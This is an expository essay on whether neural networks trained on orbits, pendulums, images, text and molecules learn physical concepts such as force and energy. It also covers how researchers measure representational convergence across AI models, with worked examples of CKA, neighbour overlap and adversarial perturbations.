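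Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. The same researchers studied networks trained on simulated supernova explosions, and all the networks predicted badly. Using linear probes, they found almost no information about energy in the networks, with correlations of about 0.2 at most. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

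The two groups' results are compatible because the groups ran different tests, both of which a physics student who understood Newton would pass. Internò and colleagues found approximate information about force in the network, and Vafa and colleagues found that this information did not help the network learn about force from a few examples.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment by a third group, with a smaller training set of 100,000 single-planet systems. The researchers fine-tuned a transformer on 25 true forces from each of 16 orbits and compared the directions of its predicted forces with the true ones. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.34, where 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are at right angles. It rose to 0.54 when the researchers gave positions relative to the star and added a training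 task about how each body's representation changes over time. Both averages are low, given that the true force always points straight at the star, and each comes from a single training run.

Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts can violate physical laws more. A design that compares pairs of bodies reduced the squared error of the forecasts by about two thirds, but a planet's angular momentum, which Newton's laws require to stay constant, drifted more than before.

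### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how the coordinates were given to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 was closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6. Even after 20 billion words of training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the lists of numbers the network used to represent these words with an *R*² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

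Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But each forecast became part of the input for the next, so small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with small errors in them. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best networks that used bins.

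The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could use. They probed for the force on the planet and for the quantities that describe its elliptical orbit, such as its length, width and orientation.

| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the short memory encoded Newton's force almost perfectly. The one with the long memory encoded Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly and made better forecasts.

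We can see why from the equations. If *a* is the planet's acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between observations, then for short intervals

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + *a*(Δ*t*)².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at the same speed, so a network that has the last two positions needs only the acceleration to predict the next one. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. In the units of this experiment, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and observations are 0.2 time units apart, so gravity shifts the next position by about 0.04. The *R*² of 0.999 is less surprising than it sounds, because a network could hardly make accurate forecasts from two positions without calculating something very close to the force.

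A longer record makes another method possible. If the star is at the origin, every position (*x*, *y*) on the ellipse, at distance *r* from the star, satisfies

*r* + *Ax* + *By* = *C*,

where *A*, *B* and *C* are constants that determine the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. Three positions are enough to find the three constants, and with a hundred positions random errors largely cancel out. With only two positions, errors matter much more. A planet at distance 1 moves about 0.2 between observations, while the noise that worked best in training was typically about 0.1 in each coordinate, so two noisy positions give only a rough idea of where the planet is heading. Liu and colleagues think this is why the network with the longer memory made better forecasts.

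Accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipse over Newton's concept of force. The network was pushed towards force by a short memory, which the researchers imposed because they knew that in Newton's theory the future depends only on the present positions and velocities. The experiment shows that something like the concept of force can arise in a network without anyone mentioning force. It gives us no reason to think that more capable learners will be pushed towards it, since the network with more information had less need of it. Kepler also used long records, those of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, to find his ellipses.

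However, these networks learned only about single planets, for which ellipses work perfectly. An ellipse can't describe three stars of similar mass that circle one another, or explain why a pendulum swings, but Newton's laws also cover both. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that calculates forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. A learner with more varied experience might therefore have a reason to prefer forces even if it had a long memory. Every star in the simulations also had the same mass, so neither network had a chance to learn how gravity depends on mass.

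### Information that a network does not use

A probe can find a quantity in a network even if the network doesn't use it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, demonstrated this with a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an *R*² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the network's internal representation that encodes energy with the corresponding part from another state of the pendulum, and let the network finish its prediction. The replacement barely changed the prediction, and the small changes it made had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy.

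They then trained a new output to predict the pendulum's highest angle, which depends only on its energy. The same replacement now changed the output as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. The network had contained the information about energy from the start, but did not need it to predict the next moment because it already had the position and velocity.

Liao and Cao obtained similar results with an electrical circuit, orbits and waves, and with Poseidon-B, a much larger network trained on fluid flow. For waves, the goal even affected whether the network contained the information. A probe recovered energy with an *R*² of only 0.13 from a network that predicted the next state, but with an *R*² of 0.99 from one whose task required energy. Their method may understate how much a network uses a quantity, because they replaced only one copy of the information and the network can hold several.

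Even a network that has learned nothing can get a high score. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random weights passed a threshold the same researchers had used before. This can happen because a network that scrambles positions and velocities without losing information may still allow a probe to score well.

Liu and colleagues also rely on linear probes, so we should be cautious about saying that their networks use force or ellipses. The case for force is stronger, because the equation for the next position is a separate reason to expect a network given two positions to calculate force.

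### One rule for several systems

Liao and Cao mostly trained a separate network for each system. Training a network only on pendulums does nothing to teach it that energy also matters in electrical circuits. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) instead trained each network on several mechanical systems and required it to use one rule for all of them.

The networks receive an object's position, *x*, and its velocity, *y*. For each system, one part of the network learns a function *S*(*x*, *y*). Another part, which all the systems share, predicts the object's acceleration by adding up 172 candidate terms, each with an adjustable weight. The terms combine *x* and *y* with the rates at which *S* changes. With suitable weights, *S* can be the total energy (as in the Hamiltonian formulation), roughly the kinetic energy minus the potential energy (as in the Lagrangian one),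 or a less familiar function.

The researchers began with a mass on a spring, whose acceleration in suitable units is simply −*x*. One term would have been enough, but after training, a network still had 42 significant weights. To see how so many terms can survive, suppose that *S* = *x*² + *y*². Write *S*ₓ for the rate at which *S* changes with *x*, and *S*ₓₓ for the rate at which *S*ₓ changes with *x*. Then *S*ₓ = 2*x* and *S*ₓₓ = 2, so

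−½*S*ₓ = −*x* and −½*S*ₓₓ*x* = −*x*.

The two terms look different but always give the same answer, so the network can mix them in any proportion, and no amount of data about springs could determine which one it should keep.

The two terms differ for a pendulum. In suitable units, its acceleration is −sin *x*, where *x* is the angle, and its energy is *S* = ½*y*² + 1 − cos *x*. The term −*S*ₓ equals −sin *x*, the correct acceleration, but −*S*ₓₓ*x* equals −*x* cos *x*. At an angle of one radian, these are −0.84 and −0.54. A rule that used the second term would work for springs but fail for pendulums, unless the network found another *S* that made the rule work.

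Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each from different random weights, and added physical systems one at a time. They started with the spring and the pendulum, then added gravity, a spring with a mass that moves at close to the speed of light, and two invented systems. Some networks failed when a new system was added, and a few of these recovered when they had to learn another. On average, the number of significant terms fell.

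More than 90% of the networks trained on only the spring or the pendulum had functions that resembled the Hamiltonian. As the systems became more complicated, the networks' functions came to resemble the Lagrangian more. For a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), the researchers could reconstruct the Lagrangian terms from the network's terms with an *R*² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

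The design of the networks explains much of this apparent convergence on a single best way to write mechanics. The design assumes that every system has a single function *S* whose rates of change determine the motion, which is the main idea the two formulations share. It also assumes that one rule covers every system.

The choice of inputs matters too. Hamilton's equations use momentum, but the networks received velocity. Near the speed of light the two are no longer proportional, so the Hamiltonian terms stop fitting. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the shift is not very surprising, because the Hamiltonian form does not fit well in their coordinates. If their simulated instruments had measured momentum, the networks might have settled on the Hamiltonian.

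They also give a qualified yes to the question in their title. They trained 50 networks on each of four systems and found that the main pattern of activity in the final layer was strongly correlated across networks. But they report that for these simple systems this pattern is mostly the true acceleration. Any networks that predicted the acceleration correctly would therefore share the pattern, whichever of the 172 terms they used.

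### What earlier experiments built in

Earlier researchers who recovered known physics from data had usually built more of that physics into their programs. Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, gave a program four habits of human physicists. It split a problem among several theories, favored simple theories, tried to unify them, and kept old theories to try on new problems. They tested it in simulated worlds that combined gravity, electromagnetism, springs and bouncing. Its squared errors were typically about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary neural network of similar complexity.

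The preference for simplicity worked by counting bits. If the program estimates a quantity as 1.4999917, recording that number to a precision of 1/16,384 takes about 14.6 bits under Wu and Tegmark's rules, while the fraction 3/2 takes only 3. The program adopts 3/2 if it fits the data about as well. This preference works well in worlds that researchers have built from simple formulas, but a learner without it might never correct an exponent of 1.9999 to 2.

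In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues described SciNet, a network that had to compress its observations into a few stored numbers before making predictions. They gave it the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. The stored numbers it learned were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, so the network had in a sense moved from an Earth-centred description to a Sun-centred one, as Copernicus did. But the researchers had required each stored number to change by a constant amount at every step. The angles around the Sun nearly do this, while the direction of Mars in our sky sometimes reverses.

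Pablo Lemos and colleagues went further in 2022, using 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their large moons to recover Newton's law of gravity and the bodies' masses. They used a graph network, in which each body sends every other body a list of numbers called a message. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that such messages can readily be interpreted as forces. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. The network learned how the force depends on mass and distance, but the researchers supplied the concept of force.

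More recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a method that selected the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids. For 31 held-out asteroids, the law predicted accelerations almost as well as a separate fit to each one. However, the method still worked with accelerations along the line to the Sun, which Ptolemy would not have chosen to measure.

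*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a result closer to Kepler's laws than to Newton's. Its network learned from simulated positions and velocities without any physical labels. The frequencies in its representations scaled with orbit size *a* as *a*^(−1.4991), very close to the *a*^(−3/2) of Kepler's third law, under which a planet with an orbit four times as large takes eight times as long to complete it. The researchers supplied the orbit sizes for this comparison and already knew which relation to look for.

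Some problems have no familiar answer to look for. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) studies systems of several planets, which can look stable for a very long time before two planets collide or one is thrown out. The researchers trained a network to construct its own variables and use them to predict when this will happen, then turned both steps into equations that people can read. Physicists had not given the network these variables, although it learned from simulations that physicists had written using Newton's laws.

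In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues trained networks on videos of moving objects without supplying any coordinates, an approach that assumed less than most. They then estimated how many independent numbers each network needed to describe the motion. For a double pendulum, the estimate was about 4.7, reasonably close to the correct number, 4 (the angles of the two arms and the speeds at which those angles change). Two of the network's variables roughly followed the angles, but the researchers could not identify the others.

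Retraining the network from new random weights changed the variables but not their number. We would expect the variables to change, because in the mathematics of latent variables, swirled coordinates fit the data as well as the original ones. But the number could not fall below four, because no three numbers can describe the double pendulum fully and smoothly. Two learners with the same videos might therefore agree that the double pendulum has four variables, even if neither had a separate variable for the angle of either arm.

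## How far trained AI models agree with one another

The networks in those experiments were small, and each learned from a few systems that researchers had picked. Larger AI models learn from photographs, text, video or molecules, and many groups have trained them with different designs. Researchers can give the same inputs to dozens of these models and measure the similarity of their representations, which is called representational alignment.

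### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text should become more alike as they improve.

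"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared how 78 vision models represented photographs of places. The models that did well on a wide range of other tasks had more similar representations than the models that did badly. The paper also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities among its representations of the captions matched those among the vision models' representations of the pictures. The match was also closer when the captions were more detailed.

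Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Each additional task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to find the best of those that remain, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised learner that sets the similarity of two things, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two things occur close together. Suppose that dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leashes in 0.5% and both in 0.4%. The ratio is 0.004/(0.01 × 0.005) = 80, and its logarithm is about 4.4. A learner that saw every scene and a learner that read a complete description of every scene would count the same co-occurrences, so both would get 4.4.

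The proof requires each picture and each description to contain everything about the scene. Real pictures and descriptions leave things out. Huh and colleagues ask, for example, how a picture could convey a belief in free speech. Quanta Magazine reports a related objection from Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who advised three of the four researchers. He points out that Wikipedia's pictures and captions are meant to contain much the same information, whereas people visit art museums because a catalogue is no substitute for seeing the art.

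### Two measures of similarity

We can't compare two networks' lists of numbers number by number, because the third number in one list doesn't correspond to the third number in the other. Researchers therefore compare the pattern of similarities inside one network with the pattern inside the other. For example, suppose three networks each represent five things by a single number.

| | Car | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Jellyfish |
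|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −32 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Network B | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Network C | −32 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

One common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. We first subtract each network's average, so that A's numbers become −28, 4, 5, 7 and 12, and B's become −10, −6, −5, −3 and 24. If we call these *x* and *y*, then

CKA = (Σ*xy*)² / (Σ*x*² Σ*y*²) = 498² / (1018 × 746) ≈ 0.33.

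With one number per thing, this score is the square of the correlation. For longer lists, it is ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖), where *X* and *Y* are tables with a row for each thing and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity are the same apart from their scale.

The other measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each thing, we find the *k* things closest to it in each network and calculate the share that the two sets have in common, then average these shares. With *k* = 1, A and B score 1 because each thing has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The car is closest to the dog, the dog to the wolf, the wolf to the dog, the cat to the wolf and the jellyfish to the cat. A and B still have a low CKA because the odd one out is the car in A and the jellyfish in B.

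Networks A and C show the opposite. Their CKA is 0.99 because both put the car far from everything else, and the other differences are small by comparison. But only the wolf has the same nearest neighbour in both, so their overlap is 0.2. The average overlap for two unrelated networks would be *k*/(*n* − 1), or 0.25 here, where *n* is the number of things.

Huh and colleagues mainly used the second measure. Their highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours for each picture. With about a thousand pictures, unrelated models would share about 0.1. The score is far above chance but well short of full agreement, and they leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

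### What remains after a correction for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated networks can also get a high CKA. If two networks represented each of *n* pictures by a list of *d* independent random numbers, their CKA would be about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 pictures, that is 0.2 for lists of 256 numbers and 0.8 for lists of 4,096. Larger models generally use longer lists, so their scores rise even if they have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

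To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the pictures, and each time repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They then found the score, *c*, that the shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. They replaced each real score *s* with (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or with zero if *s* was below *c*. A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if *c* is 0.80.

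Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours also did not match across models. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are near each other. The language models they tested date from 2022 and 2023 and are much weaker than current ones.

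In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove a trend. The best score from shuffled data rises with the effective number of dimensions a model uses, so the correction subtracts more from models that use more dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of single models, without knowing whether any of them agreed with a vision model. When they compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because a drop that can be predicted without comparing any models is poor evidence that they disagree.

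Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that neighbour overlap falls sharply when researchers use many more pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 pictures are the nearest 1%, but ten out of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%. In the small collection, a dog's neighbours may be other dogs, while in the large one they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Two networks can agree that dogs belong near other dogs but disagree about which dogs are closest. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

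*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two questions, whether a measure is local or global and whether it depends on distances. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the paper uses the shortest set of links that joins all the things. In network A above, these links are car–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–cat and cat–jellyfish, and network B has the same four.

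They found that more capable models shared more of these links, as well as more neighbours, even after the correction for chance. They then required the lengths to match too, by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *τ*),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. At *τ* = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other still counts for half. At *τ* = 0.01, a difference of only 1% reduces its weight to 0.37. As You and colleagues made *τ* smaller, the scores fell and the advantage of the more capable models faded.

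The links add less than they seem to, because every such set contains the link from each thing to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculate that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. In the example of the five things, they make up all four. We have good evidence that more capable models agree more about which things are close together, but much weaker evidence that they agree about the overall layout.

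### Models that have learned nothing

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with the same designs but random weights.

These scores are not corrected for chance, and with 800 problems and lists of 4,096 random numbers we would expect about 0.84 from noise alone. But the overlap of five nearest neighbours, which would be less than 0.01 by chance, was also higher for the untrained models than for the trained ones (0.592 compared with 0.435). This is probably partly because an untrained network still gives similar representations to similar inputs. For example, even a network with random weights will represent a long arithmetic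 problem differently from a one-line question about a popular myth.

Usama and Chang infer that training makes initially similar models less alike. This doesn't follow from the similarity scores alone, because training could replace one shared pattern with another that the models share less closely but that contains more information about the world. Still, a high score between two trained models isn't evidence that they learned the same thing unless we know what they would have scored without training.

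The trained models' representations were also more similar on problems that most of the models failed. Their CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. If models became alike by getting closer to the truth, we would expect CKA to be higher on the problems that most of them solved.

### Which differences count as none

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone claiming two networks have the same representation must specify which differences don't matter. CKA and neighbour overlap scores stay the same when a network's representation is rotated, shifted or enlarged equally in every direction, but they can change when it is stretched in only one direction. Yet under the identifiability theorems, two networks can make identical predictions while their representations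 differ by such a stretch.

We could count two networks as matching if a reversible linear transformation turns one network's lists of numbers into the other's. But if the lists are at least as long as the number of things we test, such a transformation nearly always exists, whatever the networks have learned. With five things and lists of five numbers, a network that had learned about dogs would match one that had learned about interest rates. This is close to Newman's objection that any large enough collection can have any structure we like. If we instead counted every difference in distance as a mismatch, models with different designs would hardly ever match.

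How best to measure agreement between models depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to translate one model's representations into another's can allow any linear transformation that also works on inputs not used to find it. Someone who wants to know whether two minds would sort animals alike should care more about whether each animal has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why two networks might give a thing the same nearest neighbours but different distances to them. They propose that networks represent each thing as a sum of its attributes, and that different networks use the same attributes with different weights. For example, a dog could be an animal, furry and able to bark, and a wolf an animal, furry and able to howl. The dog shares two attributes with the wolf and none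 with a car, so it is closer to the wolf unless the weights are very uneven. The exact distances depend on the weights, so they can differ between networks.

Researchers compared vision and language models using a program that rewrites each representation as a short list of active features. These features were often more similar between the two kinds of model than the original representations were. On this account, Watanabe's puzzle about similarity is resolved in the same way in both, because the networks select the same few attributes out of all the possible ones. The result does not show whether those attributes come from the world or from what people chose to photograph and write about.

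Even a perfect match between two models' similarities would not settle what their representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state normally occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also occurs when it sees a horse in poor light. We could say that the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or that it means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. Landau and Keren think we must look at what the rest of the system does with the state to decide between these interpretations.

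### Objects as people and models see them

Models' concepts can also be compared with those of people. To collect human judgements for this, psychologists often show people three things and ask which is the odd one out. Most people given a dog, a wolf and a car would choose the car, but with a dog, a wolf and a cat the answer is less obvious. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected millions of these judgements about 1,854 objects. People don't always agree, so even the best possible predictor would match an individual's choice only about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for guessing.

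In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements from AI models, including one that received only words and one that also received pictures. They summarised each model's judgements with 66 dimensions. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as being an animal or food, and the objects formed groups much like those in the human data. Both models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they could have picked up the groups from how people describe things.

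Models trained only on pictures match people less well. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues compared human judgements with those of an image classifier. People relied mostly on what things are, whereas the classifier gave more weight to visual properties such as colour and texture. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision models with people. The models represented animals and food well, but objects connected with sport or royalty badly. The choice of training data and training task made a considerable difference to how well models matched people. Larger models did not match people better than smaller ones, so vision models can become more like one another as they grow without becoming more like us.

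In later work, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models often capture fine similarities but miss broad ones. For example, a model may put two terriers close together without grouping dogs and fish together as animals. Similarly, models agree with one another about near neighbours but not about overall layout. When the researchers trained the models further on human-like judgements, the models matched people more closely and performed better on several other tasks. That gives some reason to think the human groupings are useful as well as familiar.

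Researchers have also compared models with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used brain scans, most of which tested how well a language model's representations predict brain activity when a person reads or hears the same text. Larger models usually predict it better. But when one group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. These studies mostly concern stories and sentences, so we can learn little from them about whether a brain and a model have the same concept of a dog.

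### A hundred and twenty kinds of dog

Many vision models learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version researchers use most has 1,000 labels. About 120 are for breeds of dog and five are for domestic cats, but there is no label for dogs in general. Dingoes have their own label, which includes the name *Canis dingo*, so the people who compiled the list in effect classed them as a separate species, a classification zoologists still dispute.

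An ImageNet classifier's loss depends only on the probability it assigns to the correct label, so calling a Norfolk terrier a Norwich terrier can raise the loss as much as calling it a fire engine. About one label in eight is a dog breed, so training rewards telling breeds apart. When researchers compared one such classifier with a person who had practised the task, they attributed about 37% of the person's mistakes but only 7% of the network's to confusing similar kinds, such as dog breeds.

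The labels also affect what networks contain. In the classifier InceptionV1, Olah and his colleagues found units that respond to dogs' heads facing left, others for heads facing right, and others that combine the two. DeepDream, a program Google engineers released in 2015, exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture. It became famous for filling clouds and landscapes with dogs' faces. Dogs are so prominent in these networks because the organisers of a competition included many breeds among the labels as a hard test of fine distinctions, rather than because dogs are especially important in the world.

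Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with text, matched language models better than other vision models did. The match got worse after CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet pictures. The extra training probably gave more weight to distinctions that matter for the labels and less to those that matter in ordinary descriptions.

### Where the agreement about pictures breaks down

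Researchers can find the kind of noise that makes a classifier mistake an apple for a toaster by using the same calculus that trains the network. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, they adjust the picture to increase it:

new picture = *x* + *ε* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*).

Each brightness value moves up or down by a tiny amount, *ε*, in whichever direction increases the network's error. In a well-known example from 2014, a network that had labelled a picture a panda labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

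Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A typical input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the network's preference for "dog" over "cat", measured as the log of the ratio of their probabilities, changes by 0.01 for each unit of brightness in any one of these numbers. Shifting every number by 0.007 in its worst direction then changes the preference by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5, which alters the ratio by a factor of more than 30,000.

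An altered picture that fools one network often fools others with different designs, so the networks must have something in common that people lack. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They altered small pictures of animals and vehicles so that a network gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, and recorded that label as correct. A person would see dogs labelled as ships and frogs labelled as trucks. Yet a new network trained only on these altered pictures and their wrong labels correctly labelled 63% of ordinary pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

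The alterations must therefore have contained faint patterns that help to distinguish ships from dogs in ordinary photographs. Different networks find these patterns independently, but people don't notice them, so the networks converge without matching human concepts. Such alterations can still influence people, however. In 2023 researchers at Google asked people which of two slightly altered pictures looked more like a cat, and participants chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict.

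The match with people improves when a network has to use larger features. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan built classifiers that received each picture at several resolutions at once and combined the answers from several layers. Faint patterns of single pixels disappear at low resolution, so a change had to affect all the scales to alter the classifier's answer. When the researchers altered a picture until the network classified it differently, the alterations often looked to people like the new category. Other researchers soon found stronger attacks that overcame most of the network's apparent resistance to small changes, so it was still far from matching human perception. But the experiment suggests that the mismatch depends partly on how engineers present the pictures, and not only on the network's lack of a body or needs.

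### Models of molecules and materials

The broadest comparison for physics, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares 59 models on small molecules, larger molecules, crystalline materials and proteins. Some models received the positions of atoms in space. Others received a molecule as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol, and a few were general language models.

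The researchers applied four measures to each model's last internal representation, which is a list of numbers. The first combines centered kernel alignment (CKA) with nearest neighbours, and the second compares the overall pattern of distances. The third estimates how many independent numbers a model needs to describe its inputs, and the fourth tests whether one model's representation contains information that another's lacks.

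As models got better at predicting the energy of materials, their representations became more like those of the best model. The estimated number of dimensions in these representations was also similar across designs, at about five for small molecules and ten for the most varied materials. Models given text and models given atomic positions resembled each other less than models of the same type did, but more than any vision model resembled a language model in Huh and colleagues' work.

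That last result is less surprising than it sounds. The atoms in this set of small molecules are close to their lowest-energy arrangement, so the line of text nearly determines the shape, and the two kinds of input contain almost the same information. Efros makes the same complaint about Wikipedia's pictures and captions.

On familiar inputs, the similarity between models depended more on their training data than on their design. Two models with different designs trained on the same collection of materials were more alike than two with the same design trained on different collections. Nearly all the models trained mainly on materials made poor predictions about large molecules unlike any in their training data. Their representations of these molecules still became very similar overall, because they all left out much of the relevant information. This similarity was a sign of what the models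 had all failed to learn, as with the language models that agreed more on problems they failed. The remaining differences depended on the models' designs rather than their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that these models do not yet have a universal representation of matter.

The MACE-OFF family of models predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented the molecules differently from the other good models. The researchers regard this representation as a dead end because a leading competing model did much better on a wider range of molecules. If they are right, this supports the idea that fewer representations work as tests get harder. But a single case can't rule out that another unusual representation would work just as well everywhere.

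The models also had help from human physics. Most of those that received atomic positions were trained to reproduce energies and forces that chemists had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, so they did not have to discover energy or force themselves. Some designs also guarantee that a molecule's predicted energy stays the same when the molecule is rotated. Orb V3 lacks this guarantee, but a version penalized during training for breaking the rule became similar to the models with the rule built in. A version trained without the penalty was less similar. People put the rule into these models, although an alien chemist might well find it too, since it holds for real molecules.

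### Models that predict what happens next

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Their five simulated tasks were finding a way through a maze, getting past a wall, pushing a block, moving a rope and gathering loose particles. In each system, an existing vision model turned the scene into numbers, and a new network, the predictor, learned to forecast the next set of numbers. The researchers varied the vision model and kept the predictor's design the same.

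They chose one successful predictor as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it. At the start of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision models that supplied their inputs. In most tasks, the predictors attached to two quite different transformer-based vision models then became more like the reference. So learning to predict the same world seems to have made them more alike than their inputs alone would explain. The researchers also joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, and for several pairs the combined system could still plan well.

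The predictor attached to ResNet, an older type of vision model, did not become more similar. Poor performance does not seem to fully explain this. The predictor succeeded at pushing the block only 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference, but it succeeded in the maze 76% of the time, slightly more often than three predictors that closely resembled the reference. Two systems can therefore be equally good at a task and represent it differently. In longer training runs, the similarity between predictors also did not rise steadily.

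Li and colleagues did not look for quantities such as force or momentum inside the predictors. As with the networks trained on orbits, good forecasts don't guarantee that a network represents these quantities, and two networks could share neighbours without either having a concept of force.

### Comparing dogs with electrons

None of these studies measures agreement on both everyday kinds and physical quantities in the same models by the same method, and no published study seems to. We can't compare scores across studies because they depend on the measure, the number of inputs, the layers compared and how much information the inputs share. So a higher score for molecules than for captioned photographs doesn't show that models agree more about physics than about everyday kinds.

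Usama and Chang's results come closest to a direct comparison. In science, common sense and popular misconceptions, language models were more alike on the problems they failed, although for common sense the difference was tiny. In mathematics, they were more alike on the problems they solved, with a CKA of 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic and many ways to reach a sensible answer about everyday life. This fits Minsky's argument that different minds would find the same arithmetic. But Usama and Chang came up with the explanation after seeing the result, and the science problems, which included physics, showed the same pattern as the common-sense problems.

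Any comparison of how well models agree on everyday and theoretical words would have to account for how common the words are. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more about frequent words, as if the noise in a word's representation shrank with the square root of its frequency. A word that appears 100 times as often would then have a tenth of the noise. People write "dog" far more often than "electron", so models might agree better about dogs because they were trained on more text about them. Researchers could choose everyday and theoretical words of equal frequency, but they would still be testing what models learn from human descriptions.

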